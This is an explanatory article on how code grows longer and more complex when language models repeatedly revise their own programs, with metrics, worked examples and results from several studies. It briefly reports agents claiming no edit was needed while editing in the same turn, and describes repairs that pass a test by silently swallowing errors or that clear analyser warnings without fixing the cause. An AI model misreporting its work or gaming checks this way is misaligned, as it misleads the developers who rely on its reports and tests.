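# Code growth when language models repeatedly refine their own programs

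## Refinement loops and how code growth is measured

A large language model can criticise and rewrite a program that it wrote earlier. One such pass is a refinement round, and a refinement loop is a series of rounds in which each round's output is the next round's input. Code growth is the tendency of the program to get longer and more branched as the loop runs. Several experiments have found this growth, often with no gain in correctness and sometimes with a loss of security. It has become a practical concern because coding agents, in which a language model edits files and runs commands, now work in loops for long stretches before a person reads the result.

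### One round, step by step

At the start of a round, the model receives the current version of the program. Depending on the set-up, it may also receive the original task, earlier versions and the comments on them. It then gets feedback, which can be a remark from a user, a critique written by the model itself or a second model, or the output of a tool such as a compiler or a test suite. The model then returns a revised program. The simplest loops replace the current version with the revision without checking whether it is better.

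Two papers of March 2023 gave the loop its usual form. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had a single model write the answer, the feedback and the revision. If M is the model, x the task, yₜ the answer at step t and fbₜ the feedback on it, then

fbₜ = M(x, yₜ) and yₜ₊₁ = M(x, y₀, fb₀, …, yₜ, fbₜ).

The prompt for each revision therefore includes the task and the whole history. The loop ends when the feedback contains a signal to stop or after a set number of steps (at most four in the experiments), and the last version is the result. In one of the paper's examples, the first answer adds up the numbers from 1 to N one by one. The feedback describes this as slow and gives the formula n(n+1)/2, and the revision replaces five lines with two. On a set of code-optimisation tasks, the share of programs that the models optimised rose from 22.0% with the first answer to 27.0%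 after one round and 28.8% after three, so most of the gain came in the first round.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added evidence from running the code. For programming tasks, the model writes up to six unit tests, small checks that a function returns the right value for a given input. Its program then runs against them. If a test fails, the model writes a short note on what went wrong and tries again using the note. The loop stops when all the tests pass.

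Later loops vary these designs in ways that can greatly affect growth, including the kind of feedback they use. An open-ended prompt asks for improvement without naming a goal. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025), which reports twelve-turn loops on ideas, mathematics and code, gives one such prompt as "This code can be better. Improve it." (The wording in its appendix, where the code "is good", does not imply a defect as this one does.) A targeted prompt names the quality wanted, such as maximum execution speed or maximum readability in the same paper. A simplification prompt is a targeted prompt that asks for shorter or simpler code, or forbids unneeded additions. In a repair loop, the feedback is evidence of a fault: a failed test, an error message, or a warning from a static analyser, which checks code for faults or poor style without running it.

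*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve the quality of model-written code. Of these, 124 evaluated loops that return a tool's output to the model, and only 17 evaluated loops built mainly on the model's own critique. It is also unclear how much the wording of the feedback matters. When Madaan and colleagues replaced specific feedback with a generic request to make the code more efficient, the share of optimised programs fell from 27.5% to 26.0%, and with no feedback it was 24.8%.

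Refinement loops also differ in what they carry from one turn to the next. Self-Refine keeps the full history. For programming, Reflexion keeps the last program, its test results and one note. As a stress test, Javaji and colleagues ran a memoryless loop in which, from the second turn on, the model received only its previous answer and the instruction to improve it. A model that can no longer see the task can drift from it, which may account for some of the correctness lost in such experiments.

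A loop fixed at twelve turns runs all twelve, even if the program was correct after the second. Shinn and colleagues tried removing the tests from their loop on the 50 hardest problems of a Rust programming benchmark. The model could no longer tell when it had finished, so it kept editing. It solved 52% of the problems, compared with 60% for a single attempt with no loop and 68% for the full method. The drop from 60% to 52% is only four programs, so it is weak evidence. They suggest that a loop with no way to end early makes harmful edits to working code, which larger experiments could test.

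Tests can also help decide whether a revision replaces the previous version. Kadam describes a loop by Blyth and colleagues in which any failed test gives a revision the worst possible score, and the revision replaces the old version only if its score is at least as high as the old version's. The reliability of this check depends on the tests. In the Reflexion experiments, of the Python programs that passed the model's own tests, 1.4% were wrong on one benchmark and 16.3% on another.

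### Loops in the coding agents of 2026

Coding agents run one loop inside another. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, part of the manual for its coding agent, describes an inner loop of gathering context, taking action and verifying the result, in which the model may chain dozens of actions. The agent keeps the conversation but summarizes it when space runs short, and early instructions can get lost. It therefore retains less than Self-Refine, which keeps the full record, but more than a loop with no memory. It also saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version.

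Developers now build an outer loop around this inner one. *The Coming Loop*, a developer's essay from June 2026, distinguishes the two by who or what decides that the work is finished. When the model stops in the inner loop, a person reviews the work, while in the outer loop software around the model decides whether to continue. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* also defines loops by how they end, as agents repeating cycles of work until they meet a stop condition. Some of the loops it describes start at a fixed time or in response to an event, with nobody present.

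Both Anthropic and OpenAI offer a command for this, `/goal`. In Anthropic's version, described in *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, the user writes a completion condition, a small fast model checks it after every turn, and another turn begins if the condition is not met. OpenAI's agent Codex gained the command in the spring. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, explains that Codex loops until it judges the goal complete or exhausts its budget of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI advises users to name one objective and one stopping condition, but its own engineers have also used a looser rule. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes how they told Codex to review its own changes, request reviews from other agents, and continue until all the agent reviewers were satisfied. That condition is closer to an open-ended prompt than to a test suite,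 because a reviewer with no fixed standard can request another change at every pass.

These agents differ from the loops in most experiments in ways that could increase or reduce code growth. An agent edits parts of a large project and can run its tests between edits, whereas Javaji and colleagues had a model rewrite one short answer in full each turn. An agent may also run for far more than twelve turns.

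### Four measures and a worked example

*The Coming Loop* warns that if each iteration adds another small defence, a system becomes harder to understand while it appears more robust. A small invented case shows what this looks like in numbers. The following Python function adds up the numbers in a file that has one number on each line:

```python
def total(path):
    result = 0
    for line in open(path):
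        result += float(line)
    return result
```

Suppose a user asks three times for an improvement. In the first round the model adds a type check. In the second it adds an exception handler, which writes a message to the log when a line is not a number and then carries on. In the third it adds a cache, so that a second call with the same file name returns the stored answer:

```python
import logging

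_cache = {}

def total(path):
    if not isinstance(path, str):
        raise TypeError("path must be a string")
    if path not in _cache:
        result = 0
        for line in open(path):
            try:
                result += float(line)
            except ValueError:
                logging.warning("skipped line: %r", line)
        _cache[path] = result
    return _cache[path]
```

Lines of code (LOC) is the number of lines in a program, but studies differ on which lines they count. *Introduction to Code Metrics*, the manual for the Python measuring tool Radon, separates source lines from comments, multi-line strings and blank lines, and defines LOC as the sum of all four. The final version has 14 source lines and 16 lines in total. A four-line description at the start of the function would raise the total to 20 but leave the number of source lines at 14.

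The cyclomatic complexity of a function is its number of decision points plus one. A 1996 testing guide from NIST, the US standards institute, formally defines it as e − n + 2, where the function is drawn as a graph with n nodes for its steps and e edges for the possible moves from one step to the next. The five-line function has four nodes (the starting value, the loop's test, the addition and the return) and four edges, so its complexity is 2. This is the number of independent paths through the function and, in NIST's method, the number of tests it needs. Counting keywords is quicker. Under Radon's rules, each `if`, `for`, `while`, `except`, `and` or `or` adds one, while `else` and `finally` add nothing. The final version has two `if` statements, a `for` and an `except`, so its complexity is 5.

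Nesting depth is the number of loops and conditions that enclose the most deeply enclosed statement. The addition is inside one loop at first, and inside a loop and a condition after the third round, a depth of 2. Tools also differ in how they count nesting. DCM's *Maximum Nesting Level (MNL)* includes `try` and `catch` blocks, which would make the depth 3.

The growth factor is the size of the code at a given round divided by its size at the first round. Javaji and colleagues measure size in lines of code and count the model's initial answer as turn 1, so that answer has a growth factor of 1. The table uses the same method, with source lines only.

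| Version | What the model added | Source lines | Cyclomatic complexity | Nesting depth | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| After round 1 | Type check | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1.4 |
| After round 2 | Exception handler, logging | 11 | 4 | 1 | 2.2 |
| After round 3 | Cache | 14 | 5 | 2 | 2.8 |

Counting blank lines would raise the last growth factor from 2.8 to 3.2, so two studies that count differently can report different growth for the same program. The starting size matters even more, because very large growth factors are easiest to reach from very short first answers. Nine extra lines almost triple a five-line function, but a 200-line program would need 360 extra lines to grow by the same factor.

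Complexity rose by a factor of 2.5 here, roughly in step with length, and the code became slightly less branched per line. The two measures often rise together, which makes them hard to treat as separate evidence. Kadam's review cites a comparison of 787,562 pairs of human and AI-written functions in which complexity measures added little information after controlling for size. The usual limits also wouldn't catch this function. NIST's guide supports McCabe's original ceiling of 10 for cyclomatic complexity, and MathWorks' *Number of Call Levels* recommends a nesting depth of no more than 4. For larger programs, researchers have added measures such as structural erosion and verbosity, which track where the new code sits and how much of it is waste.

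### Three meanings of "monotonic growth"

For a single program, strictly monotonic growth means that each version is longer than the one before, as with the function above. If the model deletes more than it adds in even one round, the growth is not monotonic.

A weaker claim is that the average length of many programs grows. Suppose two programs start at 10 lines each. Over two rounds, one grows to 20 lines and then shrinks to 15, while the other stays at 10 and then grows to 20. Their average rises from 10 to 15 to 17.5, yet neither program grew in both rounds. The average can rise even when most programs shrink. If nine programs go from 10 lines to 9 and a tenth goes from 10 to 100, the average rises from 10 to 18.1.

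The weakest claim is that the last version is longer than the first. It can hold even if the code shrank or stayed the same length in many of the rounds in between. It may matter most to whoever has to maintain the code, since that person inherits the last version, but someone choosing when to stop a loop needs to know how the length changed in each round.

### Why growth alone is not a fault

Correcting a program may require more code. The five-line function fails on a file that contains a blank line, because Python cannot turn an empty line into a number. If the task includes such files, the function needs a condition that skips blank lines, which makes it longer, more complex and more deeply nested. The original also never explicitly closes the file. The standard fix, a `with` statement, adds another line and raises the complexity by one under Radon's rules.

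The additions in the example are a different case, but the measures do not distinguish the two. The original program accepted `Path` objects, a common way of writing file names in Python, but the type check rejects them. Where the original failed visibly, the exception handler returns a total that leaves out some of the numbers. The cache returns an old answer if the file has changed since the first call. Each addition might be right for some user, but none was requested, and only the task or a good set of tests can show whether they improve the program.

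A program's size, whether small or large, does not prove its quality. An empty function has a cyclomatic complexity of 1, and Kadam's review includes tool-driven loops in which deleted code received a perfect maintainability score. Kadam recommends reporting quality scores both for all programs and for the correct ones only, and the same precaution makes sense for counts of lines and branches.

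## Growth when the model is only told to improve the code

An open-ended prompt leaves what counts as an improvement up to the model. Javaji and colleagues used such prompts in the coding part of their experiment and measured program length at each turn. Some average lengths were more than forty times the starting length, which is large enough to need careful checking.

### The set-up

The experiment used 50 problems from DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science tasks in Python, sampled to match the benchmark's mix of libraries. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two small models with downloadable weights, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In turn 1, the model received the problem, sometimes with surrounding code, and a request for a complete solution. Turns 2 to 12 used the memoryless loop described earlier, with a single instruction repeated in each of them.

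Three of the five instructions were open-ended, asking the model to improve the code, make it better, or refine it. The researchers chose near-synonyms to see whether the verb mattered. Of the other two, one targeted execution speed and the other readability and clarity. With four models and 50 problems, there were 1,000 combinations, each with twelve versions of a program.

At each turn, the researchers counted the lines of code and ran the program against DS-1000's unit tests. They also had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, score each version from 1 to 10 on readability and on "pragmatism", meaning how well the size of the solution suits the problem.

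### Growth factors over twelve turns

The table gives the average growth factor at each turn for Claude under all five prompts, and for GPT-OSS-20B and Llama under one open-ended prompt each.

| Turn | Claude, "make it better" | Claude, "refine" | Claude, "improve" | Claude, speed | Claude, readability | GPT-OSS-20B, "refine" | Llama, "improve" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
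| 2 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 4.3 | 6.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 11.6 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 26.1 | 10.7 | 14.8 | 2.8 | 6.9 | 14.3 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 44.3 | 20.9 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 9.6 | 15.8 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 47.7 | 34.9 | 32.1 | 7.2 | 9.5 | 17.1 | 3.4 |
| 7 | 48.6 | 39.9 | 27.8 | 9.2 | 8.2 | 18.6 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 47.3 | 41.8 | 24.2 | 11.3 | 7.7 | 19.2 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 46.4 | 42.5 | 23.4 | 13.4 | 7.9 | 20.0 | 4.4 |
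| 10 | 46.3 | 45.4 | 22.1 | 14.0 | 9.1 | 20.4 | 4.6 |
| 11 | 43.3 | 44.1 | 20.9 | 14.8 | 10.0 | 21.2 | 4.9 |
| 12 | 43.7 | 44.2 | 24.0 | 13.9 | 9.8 | 21.9 | 5.0 |

Under "make it better", most of the growth in Claude's code came between turns 2 and 5, when the average rose from 2.5 to 44.3. GPT-OSS-20B's code was already six or seven times as long after one round under each of the three open-ended prompts. Code from the other two models grew much less. GPT-3.5-Turbo ended at 4.3 under "improve" and 4.2 under "make it better", and Llama ended between 3.7 and 5.0 under the open-ended prompts. Claude and GPT-OSS-20B were also the better coders at turn 1, but four models are too few to establish that better coders add more code.

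Growth varied with the verb, but the pattern differed between models. Claude ended at about 44 with both "refine" and "make it better", but at only 24 with "improve". GPT-OSS-20B's code grew least with "refine", ending at about 22, compared with about 34 for "make it better". These figures are averages with no margin of error, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

### Averages that rise, level off and fall

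With Claude, the average program length fell in every turn from 8 to 11 under "make it better" and from 7 to 11 under "improve". By turn 11, the average under "improve" was about a third below its peak. Because these averages cover a fixed set of programs, they can fall only if at least one program gets shorter, so at least some programs did not grow at every turn.

Average code size rose in all eleven rounds for GPT-OSS-20B under "refine" and Llama under "improve", though some individual programs may have shrunk. None of Claude's five averages rose in every round. One of the slowest-growing averages, from one of the two weaker models, fell to 0.93 of its starting value at turn 2, after the first revision.

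The claim that the last version is longer than the first is much better supported. In every column of the table, the average length of the last version is between 5 and 44 times that of the first.

Programs can also keep changing after their average length levels off. Javaji and colleagues measured how many of the two- and three-word phrases in each reply were new to the conversation. For Claude under "make it better", 63% were still new at turn 12, although the length had changed little since turn 5. Claude was evidently rewriting much of a long program in every round. Llama repeated itself far more, with 14% new phrases under the same prompt. The paper describes a near-total collapse in novelty for Claude and GPT-OSS-20B under the open-ended prompts, which fits Llama's figure better than Claude's.

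### Prompts for speed and readability

Naming a goal in the prompt reduced growth in the models that grew code the most, but their programs still got longer. Claude's programs ended at 13.9 times their original length under the speed prompt and 9.8 times under the readability prompt, and GPT-OSS-20B's ended at 8.4 times under the speed prompt. The readability prompt made little difference for Llama, whose programs ended at 4.2 times their original length, within the range of its open-ended results.

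Claude's code also grew at a different pace under the two goals. Under the speed prompt, it was only 2.8 times its original length at turn 4, when it had already reached 26 times under "make it better", but it kept growing until turn 11. Under the readability prompt, it reached 9.6 times its original length by turn 5 and then fluctuated between 7.7 and 10 times.

Gemini's scores suggest that the prompts steered the code towards the qualities they named. Under the speed prompt, Claude's pragmatism score fell from 9.34 to 2.44. Under the readability prompt, Claude's readability score ended at 7.25, while GPT-OSS-20B's rose from 8.64 to 9.10. So a program that had grown roughly tenfold could still score well for readability, although a person would have about ten times as many lines to read, even if each line was easy to follow.

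### The fall in pass rates

Javaji and colleagues report that Claude and GPT-OSS-20B passed the most tests at turn 1, but their pass rates then fell quickly, often to near 0% by turn 4. As an example of a high starting rate, the paper gives 90% for Claude under the speed prompt. Claude had not yet seen that prompt at turn 1, so 90% is a pass rate for first answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama started lower, also declined, and did not recover.

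An almost complete loss is much worse than the small drop that Shinn and colleagues saw when they removed the tests from Reflexion. But their prompt still included the task. The experiments also used different languages, problems and models, so the comparison is only weak evidence that omitting the task matters.

From turn 2 onwards, the model's input contains neither the problem nor any surrounding code, unless the model repeated them in its reply. This could plausibly matter a great deal for the DS-1000 problems that come with surrounding code, because the answer has to use the right names and leave its result where the tests read it. If the model turns three lines into a class with new names, the test will fail even if the calculation is correct. The model may also treat a snippet as incomplete if it relies on variables defined elsewhere. Adding sample data and a demonstration would then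 be reasonable, and would also make the code longer.

The one coding conversation that the paper follows turn by turn includes a failure of this type. In it, Llama is prompted with "make it better" on a task to draw a set of plots in which only the even-numbered tick marks have labels. The first four versions pass. Version 5 fails because the function `plot_solution` is not defined, and version 6 fails because a triple-quoted string never closes. The remaining versions, 7 to 12, all pass.

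This is hard to reconcile with the paper's general description, in which pass rates collapse by turn 4 and the weaker models fail to recover. The two don't strictly conflict, because there are 50 problems for each combination of model and prompt, and one surviving program is only 2% of those. But the example gives little information about how the other programs failed. If most broke over a missing name, as version 5 did, the collapse mainly reflects the memoryless set-up and a developer could fix the code quickly. If the calculations themselves went wrong, the damage is more serious and more likely to appear in other loops. Counting failures by type would distinguish these two possibilities.

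In the same conversation, quality scores fell sharply while nearly all the tests kept passing. Gemini cut the pragmatism score from 7 to 2 at turn 2, and to 1 from turn 5 onwards. Readability fell from 8 to 3 and later to 1 or 2. Most of the edits, such as storing the tick positions in advance and removing repeated lookups, sped the code up slightly, although the prompt had asked only for something better.

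### Short first answers and the limit on replies

A 48-fold increase can be small or large in absolute terms, depending on the length of the original answer. Many DS-1000 problems need only a few lines, and the paper gives ratios without line counts. A three-line answer that grows 48-fold has 144 lines, which a developer could still read in one sitting, while a 30-line answer would have 1,440.

Programs that start short also carry the most weight in an average of growth ratios. Suppose one program grows from 2 lines to 100 and another from 20 lines to 100. Their growth factors are 50 and 5, so the average is 27.5. Together, the two programs grow from 22 lines to 200, a factor of about 9.

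Short first answers can't explain why "make it better" ended at 44 times the starting length and the readability prompt at 10, because Claude started from the same problems under every prompt. But since those first answers were short, nobody should expect a working application to become forty times as long.

The other possible distortion is a limit of 10,000 tokens on each reply. A program that reaches the limit stops mid-statement, so Python usually can't run it, and the next round begins with a broken program. This could reduce both the average length and the pass rate. The paper doesn't report how many replies reached the limit, so any effect of truncation is an inference.

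At roughly ten tokens per line, the 10,000-token limit allows about 1,000 lines of code, or fewer if the model also writes an explanation. A program that grows 48-fold would reach 1,000 lines if it began with about 21, so programs with longer first versions could have hit the limit. A five-line program would have to grow 200-fold to reach it. The unclosed string in version 6 of the plotting program could have come from truncation, but a model can also make that mistake without being cut off.

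The results suggest that truncation is at most part of the explanation. The limit was the same for every prompt, so if it alone had stopped the growth, Claude's averages should have levelled off at similar values. Instead, the readability average levelled off near 10 and the "make it better" average in the forties. Pass rates had also often collapsed by turn 4, when Claude's average was 26 and still climbing steeply under "make it better", and 2.8 under the speed prompt. Few programs can have been near the limit by then, unless the first answers were already long. The loss of the task is a more likely cause of the early failures, and truncation may have added to the later ones.

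Both explanations are easy to test. Researchers could repeat the original problem at every turn in one set of conversations, and they could record which replies hit the limit to determine whether any were truncated.

### A whole application

Starting with a much larger program avoids the problem of tiny first answers. *The highest quality codebase* (Gricha, December 2025) describes leaving Claude to improve an entire application, unsupervised, for some 200 rounds. The codebase, including its tests, grew much larger. Because the model was editing a real project, each round could draw on everything already in it.

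The experiment is one developer's trial on one project, with no second prompt for comparison, so it can't show how much of the growth came from the wording. The total line count also mixes code the application has to run with extra tests, which many developers would want. Readers on the forum Hacker News objected that the prompt had set a bad objective. One said that Claude, given an error message, often found the cause faster than they could, but struggled to get beyond basic suggestions when asked whether anything could be improved.

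That objection is a fair defence of the model, but it is less reassuring about the practice of repeatedly asking for improvements. People do make requests in these terms, and a script can easily repeat them hundreds of times.

### Newer models that remember the conversation

Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, came closest to repeating the coding experiment on newer models. They tested two coding agents, Codex (with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5) and Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8). Each agent kept its full conversation history. Another model played the user and asked ten times for more refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. It could not say what to change, where, or why.

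The researchers used 60 Java codebases, of which 50 were textbook algorithms of 13 to 229 lines and 10 were highly graded student projects of 1,395 to 2,065 lines. They chose tidy code so that an agent with good judgment would make at most one pass and then decline to make further changes. The agents left the code alone in only 454 of 3,000 turns.

The study measures churn, the number of lines an agent adds, deletes or edits, divided by the length of the original program. An agent that deletes 50 lines of a 100-line program and adds 50 new ones in every round has a churn of 1 per round, but the program stays at 100 lines. On the small programs, average churn before the agent first left the code unchanged ranged from 8.2 for Sonnet 4.6 to 31.0 for GPT-5.4. Because churn doesn't measure growth, the 31.0 is not comparable to Claude Sonnet 4's growth factor of 48.

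However, high churn does imply some growth. In one round, an agent can't delete more lines than the old version has or add more than the new version has. A program that stayed at its original length could reach a churn of at most 2 per round, or 20 over ten rounds, but GPT-5.4 averaged 31. If the study counted lines consistently, GPT-5.4's programs must have averaged at least one and a half times their original length over the run.

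The agents also added more classes, methods and similar elements than they deleted. On the small programs, Opus 4.8 added 42.1 on average and deleted 6.6, Sonnet 4.6 added 16.9 and deleted 4.1, and GPT-5.4 added 47.9 and deleted 16.4. The agents split code into new methods or classes far more often than they merged pieces back together. GPT-5.5 averaged 8.0 splits and 0.3 merges per small program. However, GPT-5.4 backtracked a good deal, later removing an average of 13 elements per program that it had added itself.

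The results on the student projects confirm that the starting size strongly affects the ratio. Churn before the first pause ranged from 0.47 for Opus 4.8 to 0.88 for GPT-5.4, compared with 9.4 and 31.0 on the small programs. The agents still changed a lot of code, since a churn of 0.88 on a 1,500-line project is 1,320 lines. In another trial on large open-source repositories, including Elasticsearch and Spring Boot, the ratios were even smaller, but single turns still changed thousands of lines.

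On the small programs, Opus 4.8 first paused, leaving the code unchanged, at turn 3.2 on average and Sonnet 4.6 at about turn 5, while the GPT models generally kept editing until close to turn 10. During one pause an agent replied, "I won't make changes just because the request is repeated." Others asked for a concrete goal. But the simulated user kept asking, and Opus 4.8 resumed editing. Its churn was 9.4 before the first pause and 6.7 after it, for a total of 16.1, compared with 9.7 for Sonnet 4.6 and 9.9 for GPT-5.5. A single round without edits is therefore weak evidence that later rounds will leave the code unchanged.

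Jiang and colleagues also report, based on a keyword search, that agents often edited the code in the same turn in which they said no edit was needed. Edits appeared in 28% of all the turns the search flagged, and in 36% of those from Sonnet 4.6 on the small programs. These rates are uncertain because the method can't distinguish real inconsistencies from turns the search flagged by mistake.

Measures of complexity, suspicious patterns and estimated repair work all improved sharply after the first round and then changed little. Later rounds kept adding code and increased coupling, the degree to which classes depend on one another. At least by these measures, that is a reason to stop after one round of open-ended refactoring on tidy code.

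The pattern also appeared when the researchers simulated an expert who gave concrete refactoring directions, and churn before the first pause increased. In a separate test on a single program, GPT-5.5 kept editing even with more reasoning effort, and it added and removed the same elements more often.

Unlike the memoryless loop, these agents had a record of the original code and every earlier request, yet they still added far more code than they removed. Lost context therefore can't fully explain the growth. It is still unclear whether lost context caused the failed tests, because Jiang and colleagues did not check that the refactored programs still worked.

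## Repair loops driven by tests, errors and code analysers

In a repair loop, the model receives feedback about a particular fault, so the loop can end once that fault is fixed. A program that passes the check from the start never enters the loop. Repeated requests for refactoring have no such stopping point, because no version of a program can satisfy them permanently.

A repair can need very little code. When the five-line function that adds up the numbers in a file fails on a blank line, a model that sees the `ValueError` can add the one missing condition. The function then has six source lines and a growth factor of 1.2, compared with 2.8 after the three open-ended rounds.

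A failed test limits how long the loop runs, but not how much code a repair adds. The model could wrap the summing step in an exception handler that ignores every line Python can't read as a number. The test would still pass, but the function would have eight lines and would silently leave out mistyped numbers. A loop that meets several faults in turn can accumulate patches like this one.

### ChatGPT's repairs in 2023

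Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *No Need to Lift a Finger Anymore?*, measured complexity before and after repair. They gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, 728 problems from the programming-exercise site LeetCode in five languages, plus 54 coding scenarios prone to security weaknesses. LeetCode's automatic judge tested the solutions to its problems, and the analyser CodeQL, backed by manual checks, checked the code for the security scenarios for vulnerabilities. If a program failed, ChatGPT received the feedback in the same conversation and tried again, for up to five rounds. When the conversation outgrew the model's 4,096-token limit, the researchers removed the oldest messages and restated the problem.

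The repairs generally left a program's complexity level unchanged or raised it. The study used both cyclomatic complexity and cognitive complexity, a related measure that adds points for nesting. Each level covers a range of values, so a program could gain a branch or two and still be counted as unchanged.

Some repairs may have needed the extra branches, but ChatGPT was relatively weak at correcting wrong solutions, so in other cases the branches probably didn't help. It did much better on the security scenarios, removing more than 89% of the vulnerabilities.

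Liu, Le-Cong and colleagues (2023), in *Refining ChatGPT-Generated Code*, studied faults that tests don't catch. ChatGPT wrote 4,066 programs in Java and Python, of which 2,756 were correct. Static analysers found maintainability issues in 1,930 of the programs, including 53% of the Java code and 37% of the Python code that had passed the tests. The researchers then asked ChatGPT to fix the problems, both with and without the analysers' reports. This improved code quality by more than 20%, though the effect varied with the feedback, the language and the type of issue.

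Fixing warnings can make a program longer or shorter, so a falling warning count doesn't show whether the program grew. In one of the study's examples, a short function records an item's position but never uses it. Deleting the unused variable removes two lines and leaves the branches unchanged. But Pylint, one of the analysers in the study, also warns when a function has no description, and fixing that adds lines. It also warns when a function has too many branches, which a model can fix by splitting the function in two.

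### How much each round repairs

Newer models are better at repair, but the gains still come early. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP Sanitized (257). After a failure, the model received the problem, its last program and the error message, and had up to four rounds to repair the program. Every model improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP. Between 76% and 95% of the gain came in the first two rounds.

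The paper lists how many HumanEval problems each model first solved in each round. Adding up the seven models gives the chance that one more round repairs a program that is still wrong:

| Repair round | Programs still failing at the start | Repaired in this round | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 229 | 78 | 34% |
| 2 | 151 | 21 | 14% |
| 3 | 130 | 16 | 12% |
| 4 | 114 | 4 | 4% |

The totals combine models with very different results. Gemini 2.5 Flash repaired 15 of its 22 failures in the first round and only one more after that. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, failed on 54 problems and never solved 38 of them.

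Some repairs did not involve the program's logic. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored low at first partly because its reasoning sometimes got mixed in with the code that the test program extracted. A second attempt could fix that without changing the algorithm, which may partly explain why Pro had the largest gain on HumanEval.

Repair rates also depended on the type of error. The models repaired about 77% of name errors, in which the program uses a name it never defined, and about 66% of syntax errors. They repaired only about 45% of assertion errors, in which the program runs but returns the wrong answer. The message for a name error identifies the missing name, but after a wrong answer the model has to work out the cause. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) reports the same contrast across three datasets and two languages. In that study, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1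 and o4-mini kept improving from round to round, while models without explicit reasoning levelled off early. A fixed limit of two rounds may therefore stop reasoning models while they are still improving.

*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in longer repair loops, in Python and Java and on four benchmarks. The first repair attempt produced 53% of the total gain in the fraction of tests passed. By then, the programs that eventually recovered were already 46 percentage points ahead of those that did not.

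When the model saw only the latest critique, about 38% of the runs that never recovered produced the same wrong program for ten attempts. With the full history of earlier attempts, the figure was about 49%. The history also did not raise the recovery rate, and on the hardest benchmark the rate fell by 7.5 points. Keeping more of the conversation may have encouraged the model to repeat itself, though it might help a model that has lost the task.

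These runs are a clear exception to monotonic growth because the program never changes, so its growth factor stays at 1 however many rounds follow. Open-ended loops fail in nearly the opposite way. For example, Claude kept rewriting programs after their average length had levelled off.

### Do later rounds break anything, and does the code grow?

Arimbur's loop stops as soon as a program passes, and the paper counts that problem as solved from then on, so the pass rate can't fall between rounds. It therefore can't show whether further rounds would break working code. Stopping at that point is an advantage when the test is reliable, because no later round can break the program. Arimbur's results don't contradict the falling pass rates in Javaji's experiment, where the loop kept rewriting programs that already passed.

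In repair loops that never succeed, the errors can change without any progress. On one HumanEval problem, Llama 4 Maverick's program first gave a wrong answer, then failed on an undefined name, gave wrong answers twice more, and finally ran out of time. In another case, Llama 4 Scout produced a type error, a wrong answer and another type error before it succeeded. A developer could not have known from the sequence of errors alone which of the two loops to abandon.

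Neither of these 2026 papers makes program length a main result, but Arimbur's token counts give a rough upper limit on it. For four models, the paper also reports how many tokens were used to draw fresh answers, which gives an estimate for the first attempt. Subtracting that estimate leaves about 850 to 1,000 tokens for an average repair call, which must cover the problem, the old program, the error message and the new program. At roughly ten tokens per line, the average program in these calls must have been well under 50 lines long.

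This rules out programs of several hundred lines as the normal outcome, but a seven-line answer could still have doubled or tripled in length. It also covers only four rounds on small problems. The best direct evidence on complexity in test-driven repair is still the 2023 finding for GPT-3.5. A more recent but indirect comparison, cited by Kadam, tested six arrangements of models as analyst, coder, tester and debugger. The code fell into two groups whose complexity differed by 50% to 130%, and the more complex group did not pass more tests.

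### Loops guided by code analysers

An analyser can return dozens of warnings on a program that passes every test, so a loop driven by an analyser often has more to do than one driven by failed tests. In each round, the loop by Blyth and colleagues marks a few warnings from Pylint and the security checker Bandit in the code, and it rejects any revision that fails a test. Kadam reports that, over ten rounds with GPT-4o, the share of programs with a Bandit warning fell from 45.1% to 13.4%, while the share that passed the tests rose from 36.7% to 46.6%.

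In another loop, FDSP, the model receives the Bandit report, writes several candidate fixes and revises each until Bandit finds nothing. Having a second model explain the warnings seems to add little, as it improved the results by only 1% to 2%. Much of FDSP's overall gain came from drawing several candidates, which doesn't require a loop.

It is also easier to remove a warning than to fix the problem behind it. In one user study in Kadam's review, reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed CodeQL's checks. An analyser loop therefore has a clear stopping point, but it may reach that point before the code has improved. If the loop accepts a revision only when the warning count falls, it will favour the edits that lower the count with the least effort.

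### Why a loop needs an equal number of fresh attempts as its baseline

A loop with three revisions calls the model at least four times, so comparing its result with a single answer mixes the effect of feedback with the effect of extra attempts. Best-of-n sampling isolates the effect of extra attempts by drawing n independent programs for the same task and keeping the one that a ranking rule ranks highest.

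Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 60% of its attempts, and a test can reliably recognise a correct program. With four independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97%. A loop that raises the success rate from 60% to 90% in three revisions improves on a single attempt but does worse than four independent ones.

Extra attempts don't help with a problem that the model can never solve, and repair may not help much either. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* compared failed programs by whether any of the model's other first answers to the same problem had passed. If one had, the loop was 36 times as likely to fix the failed program. The loop therefore worked best on problems that a few more samples could have solved anyway.

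Code can also accumulate over rounds of revision, because each round starts from the previous program, including whatever earlier rounds added. There is no reason to expect the tenth fresh sample to be longer than the first, since both are written from the task.

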